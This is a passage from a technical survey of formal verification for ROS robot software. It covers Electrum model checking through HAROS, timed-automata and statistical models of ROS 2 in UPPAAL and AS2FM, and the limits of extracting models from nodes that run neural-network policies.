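The plug-in translates the graph and the rules into Electrum, a specification language that adds temporal logic to Alloy, which describes systems as sets and relations. In the Electrum model, each node has a fixed set of topics it publishes to and a fixed set it subscribes to. Each node also has an inbox of messages to process and an outbox of messages to send, whose contents change from one state to the next.

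The same delivery rules apply to every robot:

1. All inboxes and outboxes start empty.
2. A node's outbox holds only messages on topics it publishes, and its inbox only messages on topics it subscribes to.
3. Every message in an outbox eventually reaches the inbox of every subscriber, and eventually leaves the outbox.
4. A message can be in an inbox only if it was previously in the outbox of a node that publishes on its topic.

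A node's rules connect its inbox to its outbox. For example, if Controller's outbox contains a command other than 0, its inbox must have held a `/tel` message with the same value in some earlier state. Electrum treats such rules as facts, so it considers only runs that satisfy all of them. It treats each system property as an assertion and searches these runs for one that violates it. If it finds one, the plug-in translates the run back into ROS terms, and HAROS shows it as a list of messages or as a diagram with the nodes and topics involved highlighted.

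The delivery rules set no time limits. Two subscribers may receive the same message at different moments, and a later message may arrive before an earlier one. These rules over-approximate ROS, so some counterexamples may be false alarms.

The model assumes that every message arrives, although a ROS subscriber drops its oldest messages when its queue is full. This matters a great deal for liveness properties, because a lost danger reading never causes a stop. It matters less for safety properties, because up to the moment of a violation, a lost message looks the same as one that has not arrived yet.

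### Replacing numbers with classes

Electrum passes its search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such solvers handle large sets of numbers poorly, so the plug-in distinguishes between numbers only where the HPL rules do.

The plug-in creates a class for every constant in the rules and another for every range. In the example, the constants 0 and 1 get classes with at most one member each, and the range 0 to 100 gets a class that can have many. The plug-in then specifies that 0 and 1 are different and that both lie within the range. The solver works with a handful of abstract values, where one might stand for 0, another for some unspecified number between 1 and 100, and a third for some number outside the range. The second value can stand for 37 or 82 alike because the rules treat them the same. The plug-in also ignores message fields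 that no rule mentions.

The master's dissertation *Analysis of Message Passing Software Using Electrum* (Carvalho, 2020) notes that this method loses the order of numbers and all arithmetic. The checker can still test whether two values are equal or whether a value belongs to a range, but it cannot check that Controller never commands a higher speed than Teleop requested, or that a speed falls as an obstacle gets closer.

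Overlapping ranges can also cause false alarms. For example, if the rules mention the ranges 0 to 5, 3 to 8 and 0 to 8, the plug-in records that the widest range contains the other two, but not that the two together cover it. The solver may then choose a value in the widest range but in neither smaller one, though no such number exists.

### A robot among the vines

Carvalho and colleagues tried the plug-in on AgRob V16, the robot for steep vineyards whose graph HAROS had already extracted. The robot works near people, uses many third-party packages, and has several launch files. A person can drive it with a joystick or switch it to following a path. A node called SafetyController combines the laser readings with the selected mode and issues safe velocity commands. A multiplexer then chooses by priority among commands from different sources and passes one to the motor interface.

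The study covered two launch configurations. In `startup`, the robot detects obstacles only with its lasers, and `map` adds localisation and a path planner. The researchers and the robot's developers wrote 30 rules for nine nodes, plus four properties for the whole system. One rule limits SafetyController's forward speed to between 0 and 10.

Carvalho lists four system properties. Three require that a mode appear on the robot's display only after the matching joystick message. The other requires that the robot turn on the spot only after a laser has measured a distance under 40 centimetres or someone has selected joystick mode.

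All four properties passed in `startup`, and the three about the display also passed in `map`. The turning property failed in `map`, but only once the search was large enough. In the table, the scope is the maximum number of messages and of abstract values. Every run had at most ten distinct states.

| Scope | Turning property in `startup` | Turning property in `map` |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | passes, 2.6 s | passes, 3.1 s |
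| 4 | passes, 11.0 s | fails, 8.6 s |
| 6 | passes, 26.8 s | fails, 20.0 s |
| 8 | passes, 45.0 s | fails, 36.5 s |
| 10 | passes, 67.2 s | fails, 54.6 s |
| 12 | passes, 108.7 s | fails, 85.1 s |
| 14 | passes, 142.3 s | fails, 128.8 s |

These times come from an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory. They are short enough for a team to repeat the checks whenever the code changes, although they grow quickly with the scope.

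In the counterexample, the path planner sends a message to SafetyController, which treats the situation as dangerous and makes the robot turn, although the lasers have published nothing. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to errors that can accumulate in the robot's position estimate as it moves. The model contains no positions, so this explanation comes from their knowledge of the robot. The counterexample shows only that the node rules allow the planner to trigger a turn without a laser reading. The researchers counted it as a real violation but did not report reproducing it on the robot.

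The property printed in the paper also defines a turn too broadly, as zero forward speed with a turning speed between −100 and 100, which includes a command to stand still. The version in Carvalho's dissertation excludes zero turning speed and still fails in `map` at the same scopes, so the violation does not depend on this flaw.

The dissertation also reports that both configurations violated the property that the robot must not drive forward until someone has pressed one of the two mode-selection buttons. SafetyController's rules also allow forward motion after a press of button 4 or 5, which command a speed, even if nobody has selected a mode. This failure resembles the blind start, but the missing input is a mode selection instead of a bumper reading. Carvalho suggests a filter that blocks joystick commands until someone has activated the controller.

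### What does a pass establish?

A property may pass only because the scope was too small, as the turning property in `map` did at scope 2. Each message belongs to one topic, so a fault that spreads through several nodes needs a separate message for every topic along the way. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect developers who know the robot to choose sensible limits, but say that this needs testing on more complex systems. Carvalho suggests calculating a default scope from the number of distinct values and the size of the graph.

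The researchers kept the separate ten-state limit on run length fixed throughout the evaluation. HASLab's *Electrum Analyzer*, the tool that checks Electrum models, also offers unbounded checking, which can remove this limit but still covers only a finite number of messages and values. Carvalho considered unbounded checking unrealistic for most ROS applications because of their size.

The properties also constrain timing less than they seem to. `B requires A` only requires A to have happened at some point before B. Under the turning property, one laser reading under 40 centimetres permits every later turn, so the pass in `startup` does not show that the robot turns only when something is in front of it. An `after … until` scope can specify when permission ends. The paper includes both this scope and `globally`, but according to Carvalho's dissertation, the plug-in accepts only `globally`.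 HPL can express deadlines such as `within 100 ms`, but the plug-in ignores them because Electrum has no real-time clock.

The assumptions about the nodes are harder to defend, because a wrong rule can remove the runs that contain the fault. Suppose someone mistakenly adds a rule that Controller never publishes 0, while another rule requires a danger reading to eventually cause a command of 0. No run with a danger reading can satisfy both, so Electrum discards all such runs and passes every property about what happens after a danger reading. Carvalho warns that wrong node rules can produce false results and recommends running HAROS's test generator on each node first.

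Santos (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Safety Verification for ROS Applications*, shows why this step matters. The test generator starts a node, sends it many sequences of random messages, and watches for outputs that break a rule. On AgRob V16, Santos tested the rule that the turning speed sent to the motors never exceeds 0.5 in either direction. The test failed and led to two mistakes in a node called Supervisor:

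- The code checked the turning speed only if the forward or backward speed was within its own limits. A command that was too fast in both respects had only its forward or backward speed corrected.
- The code compared the turning speed only with the positive limit, so the robot could turn too fast in the other direction.

The developers fixed both mistakes. Carvalho's dissertation contains a similar rule for this node, with a different range, and the model checker assumes it is true. If engineers had put the 0.5 limit into the model before the fix, the checker could have used it to prove that the robot never turns too fast, even though the real robot could have done so.

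The names in a rule can be wrong too. Carvalho's rules put the turning speed in `angular.x`, but the Supervisor code that Santos prints uses `angular.z`. The names have no physical meaning in Electrum, so the mismatch doesn't affect the check, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to the robot.

Passing tests makes a rule more credible but does not prove it. To measure how much the tests miss, Santos created 322 false rules by making small changes to true ones about AgRob V16 and TurtleBot2. With a limit of 200 generated examples per rule, the tests refuted 304 of them. They did worse on the complete AgRob V16 system, refuting 37 of 48, because many of the remaining counterexamples needed three or four specific messages in the right order. Testing every rule twice took 71 hours, much of it spent restarting the software between examples.

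A failed check also needs interpretation, because loose rules and free scheduling can produce false alarms. Carvalho and colleagues found no false alarms on AgRob V16, but they expect them mainly with liveness properties, which the study didn't check. They propose replaying the counterexample on the running software. If the software reproduces it, the fault is real; otherwise, the engineer still has to decide whether the counterexample is impossible or just rare.

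### Did later work remove these limits?

The same group later strengthened the tests more than the model checker. Santos's tests and runtime monitors, which watch messages while the robot runs, can check deadlines that the Electrum plug-in ignores. The group also applied the plug-in to a prototype driver-assistance system, but Santos's thesis gives no results for it.

The node rules were still assumptions in 2021, when Santos and colleagues listed a tool for proving them from code as future work. Santos expected automatic extraction of such rules to take a lot of effort and deliver little, but suggested using symbolic execution, which runs code with placeholders instead of concrete values, to work out what a node can publish. The project page of HASLab, the group's laboratory in Portugal, lists a further paper on testing and several theses on robots with many configurations, up to 2022. None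 of their titles concerns proving node rules, adding time to the model or choosing scopes.

ROSInfer, from a different group, can supply some of the missing rules. For example, its state machine for the Autoware planner corresponds to the HPL rule `globally: /next_waypoint_mark requires /odom_pose`. But the proof that Controller's commands stay between 0 and 100 depends on the rule that Controller repeats the values Teleop sent. ROSInfer leaves out message contents, so an engineer would still have to write that rule and check it against the code some other way.

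## What do timed and statistical models of ROS 2 add?

The HAROS plug-in does not account for deadlines, but many robot faults depend on timing, such as when a queue fills faster than a node empties it or a stop command arrives too late. Several groups have therefore built ROS models with clocks. Some search these models exhaustively, while others estimate the probability of a fault from random runs.

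### State machines with clocks

A timed automaton is a finite state machine with clocks, which are variables that all grow at the same rate as time passes. A transition can depend on a clock and can reset it to zero, and a state can limit how long the machine stays there. Backeman and Seceleanu illustrate this with a lamp in *Verifying ROS-based Applications Using Timed and Stochastic Timed Automata*. The first press of a button turns the lamp on low and resets the clock *y*. A second press makes it bright if *y* < 5 and turns it off otherwise. Clocks take real values, so even this lamp has infinitely many configurations, but the model checker UPPAAL can search them all by handling them in groups.

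Halder, Proença and colleagues applied this method to ROS 1 in their 2017 paper *Formal Verification of ROS-based Robotic Applications using Timed-Automata*. In their first example, two publishers send messages at fixed intervals, a channel takes 3 to 4 time units to deliver each message, and a subscriber empties its queue at fixed intervals. Each of the three queues holds five messages. With publishing intervals of 8 and 7 units and a subscriber interval of 15, all three queues could overflow. With both publishing intervals at 8, only the subscriber's queue could overflow when the subscriber interval was 18, and no queue could overflow when it was 17.

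Halder and colleagues then modelled Kobuki, a small wheeled robot, and found that a queue overflow could erase the message reporting that a wheel had dropped. They read all the intervals and queue sizes from the code by hand.

### Callbacks, queues and executors as templates

In 2023, Dust, Gu and colleagues, in *Pattern-Based Verification of ROS 2 Nodes using UPPAAL*, wrote templates that engineers can reuse for any ROS 2 node by filling in a few numbers. A callback's template has four stages:

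1. Waiting: no message has arrived and no timer has expired.
2. Released: the triggering event has happened, and a counter that stands for the queue goes up by one. If the queue was already full, a variable called `NoOverflow` becomes false.
3. In the ready set: the executor has collected the callback for the current round.
4. Executing: the counter goes down by one, and the callback occupies the executor for its execution time.

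The executor has its own template, which moves callbacks into the last two stages. An engineer can use UPPAAL to check `A[] cb.NoOverflow`, which means that callback `cb` does not overflow its queue in any reachable state. Another query returns the callback's longest latency, from its release to the end of its execution. The model stops at a time the engineer sets, to limit the search.

The messages in these models have no contents. Dust and colleagues write that only a callback's execution time is relevant, not its function.

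There are two executor templates because ROS 2 changed its scheduling. Through the Dashing release, the executor checked for expired timers after every callback, but from Eloquent on, it checked only at the end of each round. In one experiment, a node had a timer that expired every 1.3 seconds and callbacks that each took half a second. The timer callback ran all six times under Dashing but only four times under Eloquent and Humble, and the model reproduced this loss.

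UPPAAL also found a timer latency of 1.0 seconds under Dashing, compared with 0.9 seconds in the real run. Two callbacks could run in either order, and the real run had shown only one of those orders.

Neither template covers the multi-threaded executor. Casini and colleagues explain that this executor can run callbacks in parallel if the developer assigns them to suitable groups.

### Filling in the numbers

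*A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems* (Dust, Gu and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the remaining work. It starts from a recording of the running robot instead of its source code. The tool ros2_tracing logs when callbacks start and finish and when nodes publish messages. A chain of conversions then extracts the timer periods, execution times and queue sizes, and writes the UPPAAL model. The team tested this chain on a small two-node system, checking for overflow and callback latency.

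The recordings do not show when a message reached its subscriber, so the toolchain uses the time of publication instead. They also lack some data about services. The toolchain copies the publication times into the model as a fixed list, so UPPAAL explores every order of events that fits the list, but no runs in which the messages come at other times.

The team also modelled the delay along a chain of nodes from sensor to actuator, but filled in those models by hand. Let *T* be the sensor's period, *c* the execution time of its callback, and *C* the total execution time of all callbacks in the executor. The sensor contributes at most *T* − *c* + 2*C* to the delay, and each later callback triggered by a message adds *C*. (The article's text gives 2*C* for the later callbacks, but only *C* reproduces its results.) With *T* = 360, *c* = 10, *C* = 180 and four later callbacks, the limit on the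 delay is 710 + 720 = 1,430 milliseconds, which matches an earlier published analysis. On a benchmark based on Autoware, the limits for four chains ranged from 134 to 399 milliseconds, assuming all callbacks share one executor.

In these chain models, UPPAAL only adds up precalculated delays. Backeman and Seceleanu modelled the executor's schedule in UPPAAL for the same 1,430-millisecond example and found a longest reaction of 540 milliseconds, but that figure assumes every callback always takes its maximum time.

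A callback that finishes early can make the robot react later. In an example by Backeman and Seceleanu, an actuator combines data from two sensors. The longest reaction time to the second sensor was 80 time units when every callback took its maximum time, but 230 when callbacks could take anywhere from half the maximum to the maximum. If the first sensor's callback finishes early, it triggers the actuator before the second sensor's reading is available, and that reading has to wait for the next cycle. A timed model therefore needs to include the range of execution times, not just the longest.

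Source code can supply some of a timed model's parameters without a recorded run. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (Choton, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) presents an algorithm that converts ROS 2 programs written in Python into timed automata, and proves that both forms of the model have the same executions. The timers, topics and queue sizes come from the code. The model also needs each callback's processing time, which is seldom in the code. Subscribers in the model don't share an executor, and each works through its queue at its own pace, so one slow callback never delays another.

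### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking runs a model many times with random choices and counts how often a property holds. The user chooses a maximum error *ε* and a confidence level 1 − *δ*. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is accurate enough after

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent runs. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, *n* is about 18,400, however many states the model has. The drawback is that rare faults can escape. A fault that occurs in one run in 100,000 would be absent from a sample of this size about 83% of the time.

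The result also depends on how long each run lasts. Backeman and Seceleanu modelled a factory in which cameras watch for people in the path of transport robots. They checked whether the probability of a reaction slower than 850 time units was below 5%. In runs of 10,000 units, a system with five cameras passed even when every camera always had a new picture to send. In runs of 100,000 units, the five-camera system failed even when each camera had a new picture only a quarter of the time, because a slow reaction has more chances to occur in a longer run.

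*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical model checking to whole ROS 2 systems. Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the software re-evaluates at regular intervals. AS2FM reads this tree from the robot's XML file and takes the message fields from the ROS type definitions. The user writes state machines by hand, in a format called SCXML, for the nodes, the tree's custom actions and the robot's surroundings.

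AS2FM translates each state machine into a Markov decision process, a model in which each step combines a choice of action with a random outcome of known probability. For each kind of event, it adds a process with two states, "nothing waiting" and "event waiting". Sending an event switches this process to "event waiting", and receiving the event switches it back. Two states cannot record how many messages are waiting, so an engineer would have to model the queue separately to check for overflow.

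The case study uses 14 state machines to model an assembly robot that moves a block. In the model, the block falls from the gripper half the time. The property requires the robot either to complete the move or to start its recovery routine within a time limit. The estimated probability of satisfying this property was 0.499, so the robot failed almost every time the block fell. The tree checked for a fallen block only before the move began. Henkel and colleagues replaced one element of the tree with a version that keeps checking, and the estimate rose to 1. The model checking took less than a second. Because the estimate has a maximum error of 0.01, the robot could still fail in up to one run in a hundred.

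A scaling test compared AS2FM with BehaVerify, a tool that exhaustively checks behaviour trees, on a robot moving around a square grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids up to about 110 cells wide. AS2FM was faster on larger grids because its run time grew linearly with grid size, while BehaVerify's grew exponentially.

### Searching a simplified world

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exhaustive search and simplifies the robots' movements instead. Timed Rebeca is a language for modelling independent objects that exchange messages with delays and deadlines. In the model, five robots cross a 50 × 50 grid, moving one cell at a time and turning in steps of 45 degrees.

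In one configuration, the checker covered all 19,264 states in about half a second and found no collision, and five simulations with the ROS 2 code also passed. In another, all five robots drove at the same speed and waited the same time before looking for another route. The checker found a collision, which also happened in two of five simulations. At that rate, a team that ran three simulations would miss the collision about one time in five.

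The search produced 434,615 states for ten robots, and the checker ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop with more robots or longer paths. The team wrote both the model and the ROS 2 code by hand and compared them only on selected cases, so the two may still differ.

| Work | From code, files or recordings | Written or filled in by people |
|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | Nothing automatically | Automata, intervals and queue sizes |
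| Dust and colleagues, overflow and latency | Periods, execution times, publication times and queue sizes, from a recording | Templates and properties |
| Choton and colleagues | Timers, topics and queue sizes, from Python code | Processing times and properties |
| Henkel and colleagues | Behaviour tree and message types | State machines, probabilities and properties |
| Trinh and colleagues | Floor map | The rest of the model, and the ROS 2 code |

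### A neural network as a delay

A timed model represents a node that runs a learned policy as a callback with an execution time. The engineer needs a range for the inference time (how long the network takes to turn one observation into an action), but not the trained weights.

Suppose a walking robot's policy node uses the single-threaded executor of a recent release such as Humble, with these numbers:

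- An observation arrives every 20 milliseconds, and its queue holds two.
- The policy callback takes 6 to 14 milliseconds.
- A second callback updates a height map every 200 milliseconds and takes 30.

If an observation and a map update are both ready at time 0 and the policy callback runs first, it finishes by 14 milliseconds and the map callback by 44. Observations arrive at 20 and 40 milliseconds and fill the queue. The policy callback then handles observations faster than they arrive, so it catches up well before the next map update. No other timing within these ranges makes more than two observations wait, so the queue never overflows. The longest latency is 30 + 14 = 44 milliseconds, when the map callback starts just before an observation arrives, so a limit of 50 milliseconds holds.

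With a queue of one, the observation from 40 milliseconds would replace the one from 20. Some engineers choose this so that the policy always gets the newest observation. In that case, latency is the more useful property to check.

These results would be the same even if the policy walked the robot into a wall, so judging its commands requires testing the policy itself.

The result also depends on the 14-millisecond inference time. If one inference takes 35 milliseconds, the first round lasts 65 milliseconds, a third observation arrives at 60, before the round ends, and the queue drops the oldest observation. The queue length is in the source code, and a tool like ROSInfer could recover the period of a node that runs on a timer, but the longest inference time has to be measured or proved.

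UPPAAL can prove that the queue never overflows if every inference takes between 6 and 14 milliseconds, but measurements can confirm that range only for the inferences recorded. Dust and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far execution times from a single run are sufficient.

Suppose an engineer records 100,000 inferences at 50 per second, which takes about 33 minutes, and the slowest takes 14 milliseconds. Even if the inferences were independent, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 3 in 100,000 take longer than 14 milliseconds. That rate would still allow about five slower inferences an hour.

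In practice, slow inferences are unlikely to be independent, because an overheated processor or another busy program can slow down many in a row. A much smaller delay is then enough to cause an overflow. At 18 milliseconds per inference, ten inferences and one map update need 210 milliseconds of work every 200 milliseconds, so the queue eventually overflows. A proved maximum would have to cover such conditions, which requires analyzing the processor and everything else running on it as well as the network.

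## What happens when a node runs a neural network?

Most safety rules concern the values a node sends, such as a speed or a joint angle, and the timing models leave these values out. An extractor can recover more of a policy node when more of the node's behaviour is in the source code.

### Following an extractor through a policy node

The simplified node below runs a walking policy. It is written in C++ for ROS 1 because ROSInfer only reads that kind of code. Its topic names come from NVIDIA's tutorial for a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid.

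```
bool have_state = false;
JointState latest;
Action action;

void onState(const JointState& msg) {
  latest = msg;
  have_state = true;
}

int main() {
  ros::NodeHandle nh;
  Policy policy(nh.param<string>("policy_path", ""));
  auto sub = nh.subscribe("joint_states", 1, onState);
  auto pub = nh.advertise<JointState>("joint_command", 1);
  ros::Rate rate(50);
  while (ros::ok()) {
    ros::spinOnce();
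    if (have_state) {
      action = policy.run(latest, action);
      pub.publish(toTargets(action));
    }
    rate.sleep();
  }
}
```

The callback stores the latest joint readings. Fifty times a second, the loop runs any waiting callbacks and checks that a reading has arrived. It then runs the network on that reading and the previous action, and publishes new joint targets.

Dürschmid and colleagues did not report separate results for nodes that run neural networks. The table's entries are untested predictions, made by applying ROSInfer's published rules by hand.

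| Code | What goes into the model |
|---|---|
| `subscribe("joint_states", …)` | A trigger: a message on `joint_states` |
| `latest = msg` | Nothing, because no condition tests `latest` |
| `have_state = true` | A state change |
| `Policy policy(…)` | Nothing |
| `rate(50)` and `rate.sleep()` | A trigger: a 50 Hz tick |
| `if (have_state)` | A condition on the tick |
| `action = policy.run(…)` | Nothing, because no condition tests `action` |
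| `pub.publish(…)` | An output: a message on `joint_command`, without its contents |

The resulting state machine has one flag and two rules, like that of the Autoware planner that waits for a position. A checker could use it to prove that the node sends no joint target before it has received a joint reading. However, ROSInfer has a known flaw that sometimes makes it also record a conditional loop in `main` as a response to the node's start. If that happened here, the model could publish too early and cause a false alarm.

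No part of this model depends on the network. ROSInfer leaves out message contents, so it does not even mark the joint targets as unknown (⊤). Replacing all the trained weights with zeros would leave the robot unable to walk, but the extracted model would be the same.

The model also omits some mistakes in the hand-written code. NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim*, a guide to running trained policies in a simulator, shows a four-legged robot falling over because its joint commands are in the wrong order. A message with misordered commands can still have the right type, topic and timing, so a check of the graph and the state machine would pass.

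A network can also affect when a node sends a message. For example, a node might publish a stop request whenever one of the network's outputs exceeds 0.5. If the code stores that output in a variable that belongs to the whole node, ROSInfer's rules make it a state variable with the value ⊤, and a checker has to consider both outcomes. If the variable is local to the loop, ROSInfer drops the condition, and the checker has to assume that the node may or may not send the stop request at any tick.

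Real policy nodes can be harder to analyse than this one:

- **The frequency may be a parameter.** The Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Diffusion Planner* documents a ROS 2 node in which a neural network plans a car's path. It plans ten times a second by default, but the frequency is a parameter. ROSInfer recovered 91% of the publishing frequencies in its evaluation, and many of those it missed came from parameters.
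- **The code may count steps.** NVIDIA's H1 example runs the network only on every *n*th physics step and reuses the last action in between. If such a counter also controlled publishing, ROSInfer would treat it as unknown, and the model would allow a message at any step.
- **The ROS calls may be behind an interface.** In the RAI Institute's *Controller Tutorial*, a C++ controller reads observations and writes joint targets through interfaces that each developer implements. C++ programs usually do this with virtual functions, which caused ROSInfer to miss behaviour in the Fetch robot's joystick node.
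- **The topics may come from a file exported with the network.** NVIDIA's *Isaac ROS Deploy*, released in April 2026, uses such a file to connect a policy to its topics automatically. One of its two versions reads the joint sensors directly from the hardware interface, so those readings never appear on a topic.

In the last case, even the connections may be missing from the source code. HAROS, ROSDiscover and ROSInfer look for topic names in code and launch files, but a tool could be extended to read the exported file, which is plain text.

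### Four assumptions behind extraction

Extracting a useful finite model from a node's source code relies on four assumptions:

1. The node's behaviour is finite.
2. Only a few of its states matter.
3. The distinctions that matter appear as conditions in the code.
4. The model stays valid until the code changes.

**Finite behaviour.** A neural network meets this assumption because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The H1 policy reads 69 numbers. At 32 bits each, they have 2²²⁰⁸ possible combinations, a number with 665 digits. Camera images have far more. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels as 256 to the power of 1,800,000. Both numbers are finite, so a complete table of inputs and outputs exists in principle, although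 its size is a separate problem.

Hand-written ROS nodes often have few states. Dürschmid and colleagues found that many nodes keep no state and just turn each input into an output. In the others, most state variables are true-or-false flags, and only a few nodes have more than three state variables (three flags give eight possible states).

The hand-written part of the policy node is just as simple, with a single flag. But a question about the joint targets also involves the network's inputs, including the previous action. For the H1, the previous action is 19 numbers, with 2⁶⁰⁸ possible combinations. A checker could manage this if it could group all inputs that lead to equivalent commands, but it would first have to find the boundaries between the groups.

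In hand-written code, an engineer can often read these boundaries directly. A programmer who wants a robot to stop when it is less than 0.4 metres from an obstacle might write `if (d < 0.4) v = 0;`. An extractor can get both the test and the threshold from that line.

A very small network could behave in a similar way. Suppose it computes the speed *v* from the distance *d* as

*v* = 0.2 × max(0, 5*d* − 2).

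This robot also stops at 0.4 metres, because 5*d* − 2 is zero there. But the code contains only a general formula, max(0, *wd* + *b*), and the program loads *w* = 5 and *b* = −2 from a file. If retraining changes *w* to 4, the robot stops at 0.5 metres instead.

Anyone with the file can work out this boundary, because the network has one input and one unit. The Unitree Go2 policy that Kordos and colleagues describe has 188 inputs and 896 units in its hidden layers. If its units worked like the one above, each first-layer unit's boundary could depend on all 188 inputs, and the boundaries in later layers would depend on the earlier layers. If its units were smooth, their outputs would change gradually, with no sharp boundaries to find.

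Hand-written code does not always meet this assumption either. A simple controller may set the speed to a constant times the distance, without checking any condition, and read the constant from a parameter. An engineer can work out the largest possible speed from this formula by hand, but not from one with 260,000 weights.

For hand-written nodes, a tool can keep an extracted model valid by reanalysing only what has changed, as long as it tracks launch files and parameters as well as code. But a new set of weights can change a policy's behaviour without changing any of these.

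Developers already replace networks this way. According to AgiBot, which makes the X2 robot, an engineer installs a new policy on it by copying the network file into a folder and updating the file's path in a settings file. If the new file has the same name as the old one, even the settings stay the same.

The Autoware Foundation's *Diffusion Planner for Autoware* (2026) describes a numbering scheme in which the major version changes when the network's inputs, outputs or architecture change, and the minor version changes when only the weights do. But the only minor release it lists, 3.1, contains the same weights as 3.0 in a simplified file. A settings file specifies which version the node loads.

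Comparing the running system with a model of its graph would not reveal new weights. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) presents a monitor that makes this comparison every five seconds. It checks for missing or unexpected nodes, wrong message types and broken connections, and retraining alone changes none of these. An engineer could detect new weights by storing a checksum of the weights with each verification result, but this would not show how the robot's behaviour had changed.

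Because the formal model does not depend on the network's weights, a proof that the node never publishes before its first joint reading still holds after retraining. A proof about deadlines also holds if the inference time stays within the assumed range, but a new architecture can change that time. For example, version 4.0 of the Autoware planner raised the number of map lines the network takes in from 10 to 60, so an engineer should measure the inference time again.

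### Replacing Controller with a network

The HAROS plug-in does model what nodes send, using the engineers' rules. In the earlier example by Carvalho and colleagues, Teleop sends speeds from 0 to 100, Base reports danger or safety, and Controller sends commands to Base. The property to check is that every command is in the range 0 to 100.

Suppose a team replaces the hand-written Controller with a small neural network. The network takes the latest values from Teleop and Base and outputs a speed, which the node rounds to a whole number. The topics stay the same, so HAROS extracts the same graph. Carvalho and colleagues did not test a learned Controller, but the results follow from the rules of their model.

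If nobody writes rules for the new Controller, it is an unconstrained node, so the model allows it to send any well-typed message at any time. The range property then fails because Controller can send 500 before it has received anything, with no other node between it and Base. The counterexample may be a false alarm, since the trained network may never output 500, but the model does not exclude that output.

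If the team keeps the four rules written for the old Controller, the Electrum model is identical to the original, and the range property passes again. The proof relies mainly on the rule that any command other than 0 repeats a value Teleop has already sent.

With the old Controller, a programmer could look for the line of code that copies the value, but the new Controller has no such line. A network trained to pass values on might turn 57 into 57.6, which the node rounds to 58. This breaks the rule but stays within the range. If the network turns 100 into 100.6, the node sends 101, and the real robot violates a property that the checker has just passed. Electrum doesn't check this run because it breaks one of the rules.

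A weaker rule, that Controller's commands always stay between 0 and 100, would only restate the system property, and the team would still have to show that the network obeys it.

The HAROS test generator needs only a node's inputs and outputs, so it should also work on a learned Controller, and it might soon find that 57 becomes 58. This network has only 202 possible input combinations (101 speeds times two sensor values), so the team could test them all. The H1 has 69 inputs, so testing every combination there would be impossible.

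The old rules can still help to locate a fault. If a property fails even when Controller obeys them, the problem is elsewhere in the system or in the rules, and better training will not fix it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use a similar step for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. Its network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images rather than choosing commands. The team first checks the rest of the system with perfect estimates, to find faults in the controller that the network doesn't cause.

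Dreossi and colleagues make two such checks for a car's emergency brake, which relies on a network to detect obstacles. One check assumes the network is always right, and the other assumes it is always wrong. Where the outcomes differ, the car's safety may depend on the network, so the researchers search those situations for real network mistakes that cause a violation.

Modelling a network as always wrong may miss the worst case, because a brake might cope with a constant error but fail when detections come and go. An unconstrained node, which can produce any output, covers every mixture of right and wrong detections. It is also easier to define than an always-wrong node when the network is a policy. A detector is wrong when it misreports whether a picture contains an obstacle, but many different joint movements can keep a robot walking, so it is harder to specify which of a policy's outputs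 are wrong.

### Three classes of property

Păsăreanu and colleagues write ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ to mean that a component *M* guarantees property *P* in any system that satisfies assumption *A*. If *M* is all the software around a network, properties can be grouped by the assumption *A* that each one requires.

**Properties that hold for an unconstrained node.** Here *A* is "true", so the property holds whatever the network computes. Suppose a launch file remaps the wheeled robot's policy output to `/cmd_vel_raw`, and a hand-written filter is the only node that publishes on `/cmd_vel`. If the filter sends nothing until it receives a bumper reading, no command reaches the motors before then, even if the policy publishes constantly.

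Sometimes the model must also include hand-written code from the policy node. On the Go2, the start-up code enables the policy's actions only after the robot reaches its standing pose. A model used to prove that no action reaches the joints earlier must include this condition, but it can allow the actions to take any values.

These proofs still hold after the network is retrained, but they seldom cover the most important dangers. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the rest of a system will rarely satisfy a safety property without some assumption about the network.

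**Some properties need a contract on the network.** A contract states what a node guarantees about its outputs if its inputs meet certain conditions. One such property is that no joint target for the H1 is ever more than 0.4 radians from the default pose. The hand-written code multiplies each of the network's outputs by 0.5 and adds the default position, so the property holds if all 19 outputs stay between −0.8 and 0.8, a condition on the network alone.

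A contract for the wheeled robot tested by Salimpour and colleagues could require a forward speed of at most 0.15 metres per second whenever any laser distance is below 0.3 metres.

The class of a property can change when the software changes. If an engineer adds a line that limits every H1 target to within 0.4 radians of the default pose, whether the targets stay in that range no longer depends on the network. A guard in a separate node can have the same effect.

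Some properties can be checked only with a model of the physical world, such as the property that the wheeled robot never touches an obstacle. The policy's lowest forward speed is 0.1 metres per second, so even if it obeys the contract above, the robot can cover the last 0.3 metres in three seconds or less. Whether it turns away in time depends on its motion and on the shape of the obstacle.

Another example is that the H1 stays upright. The settings file from its training lists forward speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second, but NVIDIA warns in its ROS 2 tutorial that the robot falls over at commands above 0.75. The training range therefore includes commands that the robot can't follow safely.

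For properties like these, the relevant facts may not appear in any message. The aircraft studied by Păsăreanu and colleagues must stay on the taxiway, but its software receives only the network's estimate of its position. An analysis also has to model the aircraft's real position and how far the estimate can be from it.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives three reasons why systems that use neural networks for perception are hard to model: the size of the networks, the complexity of the sensors and the changing surroundings. Only the first is specific to learning. A hand-written controller can also steer a robot into a wall while obeying every rule about its messages, so proving that it won't requires a model of the robot's motion as well as its messages.

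## Can a network be turned into an exact finite model?

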